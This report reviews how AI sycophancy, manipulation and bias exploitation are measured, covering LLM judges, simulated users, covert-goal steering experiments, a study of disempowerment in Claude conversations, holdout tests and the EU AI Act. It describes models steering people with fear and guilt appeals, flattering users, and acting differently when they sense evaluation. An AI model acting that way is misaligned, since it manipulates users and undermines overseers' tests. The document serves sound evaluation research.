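In *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompt wording affects sycophancy, a judge scores an open-ended answer 1 if it is sycophantic and 0 if it is not. To validate such a judge, researchers have people label a sample of the same answers and compare the two sets of labels. The judge's recall is the share of answers people labeled sycophantic that it also labeled sycophantic. Its precision is the share of answers it labeled sycophantic that people did too.

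The simplest measure, how often the judge agrees with people, can be badly misleading when the behaviour is rare. Three people labelled 1,680 answers for DarkBench, and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with them on sycophancy 89% of the time. But the published figures imply that in every 1,000 answers, people flagged about 80 and Gemini about 86, with only about 28 in common. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with people about 92% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.27 for Gemini and 0.73 for GPT-4o, which caught 87% of the answers people flagged.

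The choice of judge model also changes the scores. DarkBench's 48% average matches the one from GPT-4o's labels alone. On the same answers, Gemini's labels give 43% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's give 32%. The Claude models scored lowest with all three judges, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the percentages. The comparison can still be skewed, because Kran and colleagues found signs that some judges favour their own company's models.

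In a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues also used an LLM judge and tested it on easy and hard cases. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, its precision was 93% and its recall 94%. The hard cases were responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives. On these, the new judge matched people's labels only 57% of the time.

When experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, they barely agreed with the judge (0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and not at all with lay raters (−0.046). The researchers take this as a sign that the judge is closer than lay raters to expert opinion. They may be right, but 0.15 is very low. A judge like this can detect a blatant guilt trip, but borderline cases remain a matter of opinion, and accidental exploitation is likely to produce many borderline cases.

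### Simulated users with specified biases

Fixed prompts show what a model writes but not what a reader would do next. A tester can estimate the reader's reaction by having a second language model play a reader with a known bias.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) used two simulated readers in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. Both read the same AI-written analysis of a question from the US medical licensing exam. The researchers instructed one to reason by the rules of probability and the other to show common biases such as anchoring. The payoff was a correct answer. If *R*\* is a rational reader's expected payoff and *R* is a biased reader's, then *R*\* − *R* is the value lost through the way the text presents its information.

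To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers gave eight models the same facts to write up. With GPT-5.1's text, the rational reader got 92.3% of the 363 questions right and the biased one 91.9%. With text from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 80.1% and 74.0%. When the models chose their own facts, the gap between the two readers of GPT-5.1's text grew from 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

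The small model's gap is hard to interpret because it may not be due to wording alone. If every text had contained the same information, the rational reader should have done about equally well with all of them, but its accuracy dropped by 12 points. Llama probably lost or garbled some of the facts.

Giving a simulated user the right amount of bias is also difficult. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) ran a classic framing experiment on simulated people. In the scenario, a deadly disease threatens 600 people, and choices tend to depend on whether a programme "saves 200" or lets "400 die". Economists should be somewhat less susceptible to this framing than others, but DeepSeek was more susceptible when it played an economics professor than when it played a shopkeeper. The same character description also produced different behaviour in different models.

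CoBRA calibrates a simulated user by putting it through classic experiments, scoring its bias, and adjusting its prompt or the underlying model until the bias reaches the chosen level. A developer could then test an assistant on simulated users who are weakly, moderately or strongly susceptible to framing. The toolkit covers framing, confirmation bias, deference to authority and following the crowd, but not anchoring or default effects.

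A calibrated simulated user may still behave differently from a real customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and too generous in their feedback. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) checked simulated shoppers against real purchases and found that the errors were concentrated among people who had not bought anything. A furniture shop that relied on simulated shoppers could easily miss that its assistant was driving people away. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models reproduced human biases but mostly failed to reproduce how those biases change when people have a lot on their minds.

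Language models can also predict a conversation's effect from its transcript. Shen and colleagues gave four models the transcripts of advice chats from their study, along with each person's starting belief. The predicted belief shifts correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the scores from existing detectors of manipulative language did. Some of that correlation may come from the starting belief, since someone at 95 out of 100 has little room to move up. The best model was still wrong by about 14 points on average, more than the 10-point shift that a harmful hidden aim produced.

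### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Only an experiment with people can measure efficacy directly. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. They ran one experiment for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

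- **Explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate, and its prompt told it not to deceive people or invent facts.
- **Control:** participants turned over information cards, which also favoured one side.

Participants in the steering conditions exchanged at least five messages with the model. Everyone then gave their view again. Participants who started on the opposite side from the goal counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started at the midpoint or on the goal's side counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for instance from 60 to 80.

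To see whether people would act on their views, the researchers offered them a commitment in principle and one that cost money:

| Domain | What participants judged | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Support for a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group |
| Finance | How to split a hypothetical $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one | Talk to a financial adviser | Stake an extra $1, which could double or halve |
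| Health | Which of two supplements to take | Talk to a health adviser | Give up part of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.

### What the odds ratios show

The study reports its results as odds ratios. Suppose that 100 shoppers talk to a chatbot that promotes an expensive sofa, and another 100 read cards that promote it:

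| | Chose the expensive sofa | Chose another | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 60 | 40 | 60/40 = 1.5 |
| Cards | 40 | 60 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

The odds ratio is 1.5/0.67 = 2.25. The share of people who chose the expensive sofa rose only from 40% to 60%, so the ratio doesn't mean that 2.25 times as many people chose it. A ratio of 1 would mean that the chatbot and the cards did equally well, and a ratio below 1 that the cards did better. With so few shoppers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.3 to 4.0.

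The next table gives the study's odds ratios, with all three countries combined. An asterisk marks those whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Steering | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
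| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The model had the most influence in finance. Among participants who started at the midpoint or on the goal's side, 17% strengthened their view after reading the cards, compared with 42% after non-explicit steering and 49% after explicit steering. The model had a smaller effect on whether participants staked money. About 52% of those who read the cards staked the extra dollar, compared with 60% and 62% in the two steering groups.

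In health, by contrast, non-explicit steering strengthened the views of fewer people than the cards did (50% versus 58%). Participants in that condition rated the model's helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form of reviews from a focus group.

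Since the cards were one-sided, the odds ratios compare the model's influence with that of cards with a similar slant. A ratio of 0.73 therefore doesn't mean the model had no influence, and the 4.76 in finance is partly due to weak cards. Measuring the model's whole effect would require another group that read balanced information or none.

Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas the UK and the US differed significantly from each other in only 5 of 12. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to commit themselves or their money. These comparisons pool people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, and some of the policies and funds were different in India. They show that Indian participants responded differently to the experiment as a whole, but not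 whether the model influenced them more or less. A developer would be unwise to assume that the results of a test on Americans also apply to people in India.

### Why counting manipulative phrases isn't enough

The study's LLM judge searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and blaming or disparaging another group.

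The rates were different when a language model took the participant's place, at 64.5% and 22.3%. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences between real and simulated participants, but they were also able to prompt the model being tested more aggressively when no real person was reading.

Explicit steering produced more than three times as many responses with cues as the other steering condition, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two. In finance, explicit steering strengthened beliefs more often, and in health it was more effective on both belief measures. So a model's propensity to use cues sometimes goes with its efficacy, but not consistently.

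Particular cues weren't consistently associated with more influence either. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

If a developer retrained a model until the share of responses with cues fell from 30.3% to 8.8%, a test that counts manipulative phrases would show a 71% improvement. But the policy results suggest that people's opinions might shift almost as much as before. Training against such a count could remove the appeals to fear and leave whatever persuaded people. The count also misses influence that doesn't depend on suspicious wording. In the sponsored-books experiment, for example, the best predictors of people's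 choices included flat descriptions of the other books.

Counting phrases is still useful, because frightening people or making them feel guilty may be a process harm even when it doesn't persuade them. Measuring efficacy also has a weakness, because it includes honest persuasion. Some participants in the finance experiments, for example, may have changed their investments because the conversation helped them understand the funds. To attribute a change to a cognitive bias, a tester has to keep the facts the same and vary only the feature that triggers the bias, such as the order of two prices.

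### Testing a model without a covert goal

In both steering conditions, the researchers gave Gemini a covert goal, and each participant had one conversation. The study therefore doesn't measure how often the model exploits biases unprompted, or what happens over weeks of use.

Cheng, Chan and colleagues came closer to an unprompted test when they repeated their medical task with 162 people who reported medical training. No model was told to steer anyone. Participants answered exam questions, read an AI's analysis and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In 19 cases, they did so even though the AI's answer was correct.

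Some participants said that a phrase in the analysis had caught their attention, which is consistent with anchoring. Many had deferred to the AI. Deferring isn't necessarily a bias, because the AI was right more often than they were. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the questions without an AI, so some of the harmful switches might have happened anyway.

A full unprompted test of a shopping assistant would need several things that these studies lack:

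- **Ordinary instructions.** The assistant should have the system prompt that the shop really uses.
- **A prediction about direction.** A covert goal tells researchers which way to expect beliefs to move. Without one, the assistant might push some customers up and others down, and the average would show nothing. The tester could instead randomise whether customers see a high or a low price first, and predict that the high price raises spending.
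- **A neutral comparison.** Another group should get the same facts without the assistant's wording or ordering.
- **Weeks of use and later outcomes.** The tester could record returns, or show customers all the sofas a month later and ask which one they would choose now.

The test would also need many people, because unprompted effects are likely to be small. If about half of customers would buy the expensive sofa, detecting a difference of 2 percentage points takes roughly 3.92/0.02² = 9,800 people per group. If 30% of people drop out over the weeks, the tester has to recruit 14,000 per group, or 28,000 for just two groups. That is nearly three times the size of the DeepMind study. At $12 an hour, the approximate rate in the medical study, paying everyone for one hour would cost $336,000. A large AI company could afford that, but it would have to delay the release while the test ran.

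A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was significantly more likely than earlier models to express awareness of being evaluated.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

Some developers cover manipulation in their safety documents, mainly as something a malicious user might do with a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, lists harmful manipulation under misuse, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2026) describes its danger threshold for manipulation as exploratory and applies it to models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that might lead to severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside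 weapons and cybersecurity.

Companies report sycophancy separately, as a fault in the model's own behaviour. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process in April 2025, but published a sycophancy score for GPT-5 that August. Anthropic reports that sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a slight increase in "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

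Anthropic's standard safety evaluations also cover user wellbeing, but its summaries combine this with other topics. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on a group of tests that also covers child safety and bias, and reports mixed results for Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on a similar group. Neither summary covers whether the model changes what people believe or buy.

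Tests for flattery and tests for misuse could both miss accidental bias exploitation. For example, a shopping assistant could pass both if it raises spending by quoting a high price first, because it isn't flattering anyone and nobody is misusing it.

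## Measuring the effect in systems already in use

A shopping assistant that raises spending by quoting a high price first can pass its developer's tests. Once customers start using it, researchers can study real conversations and purchases, but the company that runs it holds most of those records. Outsiders have to collect their own data, using fake accounts, volunteers or browser extensions.

### Searching real conversations with Claude

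In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 1,499,397 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, drawn at random from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for disempowerment, which they define as a conversation leading someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

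Disempowerment is broader than bias exploitation, since a chatbot can also mislead people by getting a fact wrong. But Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by sycophantically agreeing with what they already thought, which appeals to confirmation bias, and only rarely by outright fabrication.

No researcher read these conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with little relevance, such as requests for code, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of risk and described what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group without quoting anyone.

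A transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she does after closing the app, so the main ratings concern the *potential* for disempowerment. If a woman asks whether her husband is a narcissist and gets a confident yes, that answer has the potential to distort her beliefs even if she ends up rejecting it. The team counted disempowerment as *actualised* only if the conversation contained signs that it had happened, such as evidence that a user had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. The table combines figures from the paper and from Anthropic's summary of it.

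| What Claude might distort | Mild potential | Moderate | Severe | Actualised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

These averages depend heavily on the share of Claude conversations that are about programming. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. A companion app, where most conversations are personal, could have a much higher average even if it ran on the same model.

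Sharma and colleagues think the actualised rates are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so. Most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret. However, the team had only a handful of confirmed examples to check this part of the classification against. About a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs were classified as actualised, so a classifier that wrongly labelled a tenth of them could produce the whole figure.

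### Who was at risk and how they rated Claude

The team also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't disempowering in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Severe attachment to Claude appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe deference to its authority in 1 in 3,900. Some deferential users called Claude "Master" and asked permission for routine decisions.

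Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each factor became more severe. Part of that pattern may come from the method, because the same model rated both from the same transcript. A user's distress, for example, could have raised the model's ratings on every scale.

Among conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, but regret was one of those signs, so this result is nearly true by definition. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave above-average ratings, so a deployer that relied on ratings would miss them.

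Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models also favoured disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones that the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The reward model was therefore less of a problem than users' raw ratings would suggest, but selecting by its scores didn't correct the behaviour.

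The trend over time is harder to interpret. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, so the team used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The increase also appeared within high-risk topics, so a change in topics can't explain all of it. But it took place over several months, whereas a new model would normally cause a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles. Or people may have complained less as the models made fewer obvious errors, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

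### Emotional reliance and requests for advice

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI's definition is meant to separate healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The company warned that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

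OpenAI's figures fit an earlier study in which it found no signs of emotional engagement in the vast majority of conversations. Even among heavy users, only a small group used ChatGPT in a strongly emotional way. The new figures can't be compared directly with the Claude study, because OpenAI counted users and messages while the Claude study counted conversations. If a person sent 100 messages in a week and one expressed strong attachment, OpenAI's figures would count one user and one message.

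Later figures on requests for advice show how many people are exposed to the risk, but not how many depend on a chatbot. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that about 6% of a sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026 asked what the user should do in their own life. Of these roughly 38,000 conversations, 12% were about relationships. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report based on a leaked document. According to the report, about 15% of chats sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships or other interpersonal problems.

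On these figures, relationship advice made up about 0.7% of Claude conversations and 7% of ChatGPT conversations. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, but if it is even partly real, rates measured on Claude could badly understate how often ChatGPT users encounter the same problem.

Anthropic also used an automatic grader to check Claude's answers for sycophancy, and found it in 9% of the conversations that sought guidance, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic suggests that pushback from users helps to explain the relationship figure. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere on average, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. But six more cases of pushback per 100 conversations, each raising the chance of sycophancy by nine percentage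 points, would add only about half a point to the rate, which is very little of the gap between 9% and 25%. Pushback would have to affect Claude much more strongly in relationship conversations than in others to account for the remaining 15 points or so.

Anthropic turned the patterns it found into invented relationship scenarios and trained its next models on them. It then tested those models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data.

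### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

All these rates count the conversations, messages or users that an automated system flagged, which is not the same as counting real cases. Suppose a classifier has a recall, also called *sensitivity*, of *Se*, and a *specificity* of *Sp*, the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is *p*, the flagged rate is

*f* = *p* × *Se* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*).

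The first part is real cases and the second is false alarms. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1).

The classifier flagged about 0.5% of the Claude conversations as having moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. As an illustration, if it had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.7%, the true rate would be (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.997 − 1) = 0.002/0.797, or about 0.25%. Out of 100,000 conversations, about 250 would be real cases. The classifier would flag about 200 of them, miss 50 and wrongly flag 300 harmless conversations, so about 60% of its flags would be false.

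A classifier can flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones because harmless conversations are far more common. OpenAI compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A company can reduce false alarms by making its classifier stricter, but the classifier will then miss more real cases.

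The result is very sensitive to specificity. The true rate in the example would be 0.5% at a specificity of 99.9%, and zero at 99.5%. To estimate specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 11,500 harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues had human labels for 50 conversations, deliberately chosen to include many severe ones. Across seven scales, the model matched the human label 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% includes any moderate cases the model rated as mild, which would be missing from the rate of moderate and severe cases. The initial filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

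Checking a random sample of the flagged conversations takes less work. If 60% of flags are false, reading 200 of the conversations will usually give an estimate within about seven percentage points of that figure. But this check doesn't reveal the cases the classifier missed, and it requires the users' permission or some other safeguard for their privacy.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates themselves, because false alarms largely cancel out if the classifier makes them equally often in both groups. In the example, a difference of 0.1 points in the flagged rate corresponds to a true difference of 0.1/0.797, or about 0.13 points. But an update that changes a chatbot's style may also change how often the classifier errs, which could make a difference appear where none exists.

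### Comparison groups that last for months

A deployer can get its best evidence of whether an update causes harm by running an A/B test for longer than usual. It keeps a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, on an older version of the product for six months or a year and compares this group, often called a holdout, with users who received the update.

Suppose an update makes a chatbot more flattering. Users give it better ratings from the first day, but each week of use lowers their satisfaction with their friends by 0.01 standard deviations. After two weeks, the difference in satisfaction between users with and without the update is 0.02 standard deviations, and by the usual formula the company would need 16/0.02² = 40,000 people per group to detect it. After 26 weeks the difference is 0.26, and about 240 people per group would be enough. A two-week test with 5,000 people per group would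 probably detect the better ratings but miss the drop in satisfaction.

Real effects may not grow so steadily, but some do take time to appear. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophantic AI made people feel good in the moment throughout, but they grew less satisfied with their real-world interactions. It didn't bring them closer to the people in their lives, the way support from a friend often does. When Facebook removed quality measures from some users' feeds, the change made those users more active after a month but less active after two years.

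At the end of the test, the company can move both groups to the same version. If the groups still differ, an earlier version must have changed its users, for instance by giving them a habit or a belief. If the difference disappears at once, it probably came from the versions they were using during the test.

A holdout can't measure harm that the old and new versions both cause, which is a serious limitation. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update replaced a version that was also sycophantic. Keeping some users on the older version would have shown how much worse the update was, but not how much harm both versions caused. To measure shared harm, a company needs a comparison group without the feature that causes it. It could, for example, randomly delay some users' access to a chatbot's memory of past conversations.

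The company also has to keep track of people who leave. If the update makes some users lonely and they quit, a survey of only those who remain will understate the harm. So the company has to compare everyone it originally assigned to each group, including former customers who have little reason to answer its survey. And if it makes ten changes in a year, it can't tell from a difference between the groups which change was responsible.

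Keeping a comparison group on an old model is expensive, and its users miss out on improvements, which is hard to justify if the update fixes a safety fault. In a social network, the groups also affect each other, because users with the old ranking still see what their friends post under the new one. These are good reasons to keep the comparison group small and to apply urgent fixes to both groups, but not to do without a comparison group.

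### What fake accounts can show

Outsiders can't assign a company's customers to different versions of a system, but they can experiment with test accounts. An investigator might open 200 accounts with a furniture shop, give a random half of them a history of looking at expensive sofas, and ask the shop's AI assistant the same question from each. If the accounts are otherwise alike, a consistent difference between the two groups in the first price the assistant quotes must come from that history.

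Such an audit can establish what causes the system to behave differently, but not whether the behaviour affects anyone, since a dummy account has no money to waste or beliefs to distort. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o send goodbye messages to companion apps and measured how often the apps responded with guilt trips and similar tactics. They needed separate experiments with people to find out whether those tactics worked.

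Fake accounts may also behave unlike real ones. A script that asks about sofas every ten minutes may trigger a fraud filter or receive answers that no ordinary customer would get. Even a realistic audit doesn't show how many customers have a history like the invented one. Audits are most useful for findings about the software itself, such as that it quotes higher prices to people who have looked at expensive furniture.

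### What donated data can show

Researchers can use data from volunteers to see what a system did with real people. Users can download their chat histories and share them with researchers, or install an extension that records their feed, as Milli and colleagues' participants did on Twitter. Researchers can combine a donated history with questions about the person's life away from the screen, which they can't do with a company's dashboard. In some places, researchers also have a legal right to access platform data.

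Researchers still have to turn thousands of conversations into numbers. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) used a language model to rate conversations on eight statements about sycophancy, each on a five-point scale, and combined the ratings into scores for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. These conversations came from a subset weighted towards health, so their average scores wouldn't describe ChatGPT use in general. The prevalence correction also applies here, but it takes a different form for a scale than for a yes-or-no flag.

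Histories alone can't establish that a chatbot caused anything since, for example, people with more symptoms of depression may ask for reassurance more often. Following the same people for months would show whether the symptoms or the chatbot's agreement came first, but something else, such as losing a job, could still have caused both.

Volunteers differ from other users too. Many of the deluded users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied came from a support group, so they or their families already believed that a chatbot had harmed them. People who don't notice an influence won't join a support group for it. Researchers studying undetected harm have to recruit from ordinary users and ask about their lives without first asking whether AI has harmed them.

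### Changing the feed from outside

A browser extension can also alter what people see, which lets outsiders run a randomised experiment on a live platform without its cooperation. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment of this kind on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign and published it in 2025. The 1,256 participants used an extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, while control groups saw no such change.

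People who saw fewer of these posts ended up about two points warmer towards the other party, on a 0 to 100 scale, than their control group, while those who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers compared this difference to about three years of change in the US population.

The researchers assigned people at random, so they could attribute the difference to the reordering. The opposite results in the two groups also make it unlikely that people were just responding to having an extension installed. But because the control groups saw X's usual order, the experiment shows the effect of changing that order in either direction and doesn't establish that X's own ranking had made users more hostile. Testing that requires comparing X's ranking with a feed that lacks it, as Gauthier and colleagues did by assigning people to the ranked or the chronological feed.

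An extension can rearrange only the posts that the platform sends, and it can't show why the platform chose them. Ten days is also too short to show whether a two-point shift lasts, although Stray and colleagues found a similar 1.5-point effect in their six-month experiment.

Researchers could adapt the method to chatbots. For example, an extension could delete praise from the replies that a random half of users receive, and the researchers could ask all the users about their decisions a month later. This would work for flattery because it appears in the text of the reply. Correcting an answer that misleads by leaving out an unwelcome fact would be much harder, because the extension would have to supply the missing fact.

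### Why incident databases miss unnoticed harm

Incident databases collect cases in which AI systems have done harm or come close to it. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, indexed more than 1,200 incidents between its launch in November 2020 and October 2025. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six ways harm comes about, based on in-depth reviews of more than 200 incidents. Hoffmann then checked these categories against a random set of 200 incidents.

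Three of the six involve intent: systems built to do harm, misuse of other systems, and attacks on them. The unintentional ones are errors by the AI, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", which results from using a system in a particular setting. Unplanned bias exploitation often belongs in the last category. When a shop's page raises spending through anchoring, the system hasn't malfunctioned and no employee has failed to check it.

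Hoffmann suspects that the database under-represents integration harm. It relies on journalism, so it contains too many cases that grab attention or fit a current debate. A chatbot that insults one customer might make the news the same day, but a harm that few victims notice is unlikely to be reported, even if it affects many people. Suppose 100,000 customers overpay for a sofa because of an anchor. If one in 1,000 realises it, one in ten of those blames the software, and one in 100 of those gets a journalist to write about it, the expected number of news reports is 0.1.

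CSET's method also requires a direct link between the system's behavior and the harm. That makes sense for investigating a car crash, but a statistical harm may have no identifiable victim. An A/B test could show that a page costs customers $150 each on average without showing which customers would otherwise have paid less. Other harms build up so gradually that there is never an incident to report. Hoffmann's examples include the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of over-reliance on AI in education.

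For these reasons, the number of entries doesn't show how common a harm is, and a rise may reflect wider use of AI or more press interest. The database is more useful as evidence that a kind of harm can happen. It includes some subtle cases, usually where somebody had a reason to look. For example, the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India have been accused of rigging their search results and recommendations to favour their own products. Hoffmann describes the harm as falling on competitors, who can see their sales drop. A shopper who bought a slightly worse kettle because it was listed first has no sales figures to check, and probably never learns of the harm.

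## What the law asks regulators to prove

A shopper who never learns that a page influenced her won't complain, so regulators often have to find such cases themselves. How much they then have to prove depends on the law. They must show significant harm under the European Union's AI Act but not under EU consumer law. In the United States, a regulator can add up small losses across many people.

### The AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation

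The AI Act's short list of banned AI practices includes harmful manipulation, under Article 5(1)(a), and the exploitation of vulnerable groups, under Article 5(1)(b). Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company that breaks either one up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Two days after the bans took effect, the European Commission published guidelines on interpreting them. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that these guidelines aren't binding, so a court could read the articles differently.

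To prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish four things:

1. Somebody placed an AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
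4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to a person or group, or is reasonably likely to.

The authority also needs a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

The Commission applies the ban to systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", even though the Act uses the word "purposefully". One of its examples is a system that has learned to game RLHF. For the third element, the Act itself says that an effect is enough.

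Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took appropriate steps against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. The Commission doesn't define "incidental". A chatbot's flattery is hard to describe as incidental if training rewarded it thousands of times. A shop that shows an expensive sofa first only because it lists sofas alphabetically would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

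Under Article 5(1)(b), an authority has to show that the system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, instead of showing that it used a manipulative technique. The authority doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, but it still has to show material distortion of behaviour and significant harm. Cognitive biases that everyone has don't qualify as vulnerabilities. The Commission also excludes loneliness because anyone may experience it, so an authority that wanted to protect lonely adults would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

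### Whether small harms add up

The Commission accepts that psychological harm to one person may build up over time without being immediately apparent, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent. An authority could therefore rely on months of conversations as evidence, even if each one seems harmless.

It is less clear whether regulators can prove significant harm by adding up small losses across many people. The Act refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", and the guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant to the severity of a harm. But the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case". If a page costs each of 100,000 customers €150, the total is €15 million, but few of them have lost enough to meet that condition. A court could still give more weight to the Act's reference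 to groups.

### A case against a sycophantic chatbot

Suppose a woman in Lyon spends three months discussing her café plan with a chatbot. It keeps praising the plan and seldom mentions the risks. She invests €40,000 of her savings and loses it all. The developer trained the chatbot partly on thumbs-up clicks and never meant to mislead anyone.

| What the authority must show | Evidence it could use | Likely reply |
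|---|---|---|
| An AI system on the market | The product | None |
| A manipulative or deceptive technique | Training records showing that agreement earned a higher reward | The flattery was incidental, and the company tests for it |
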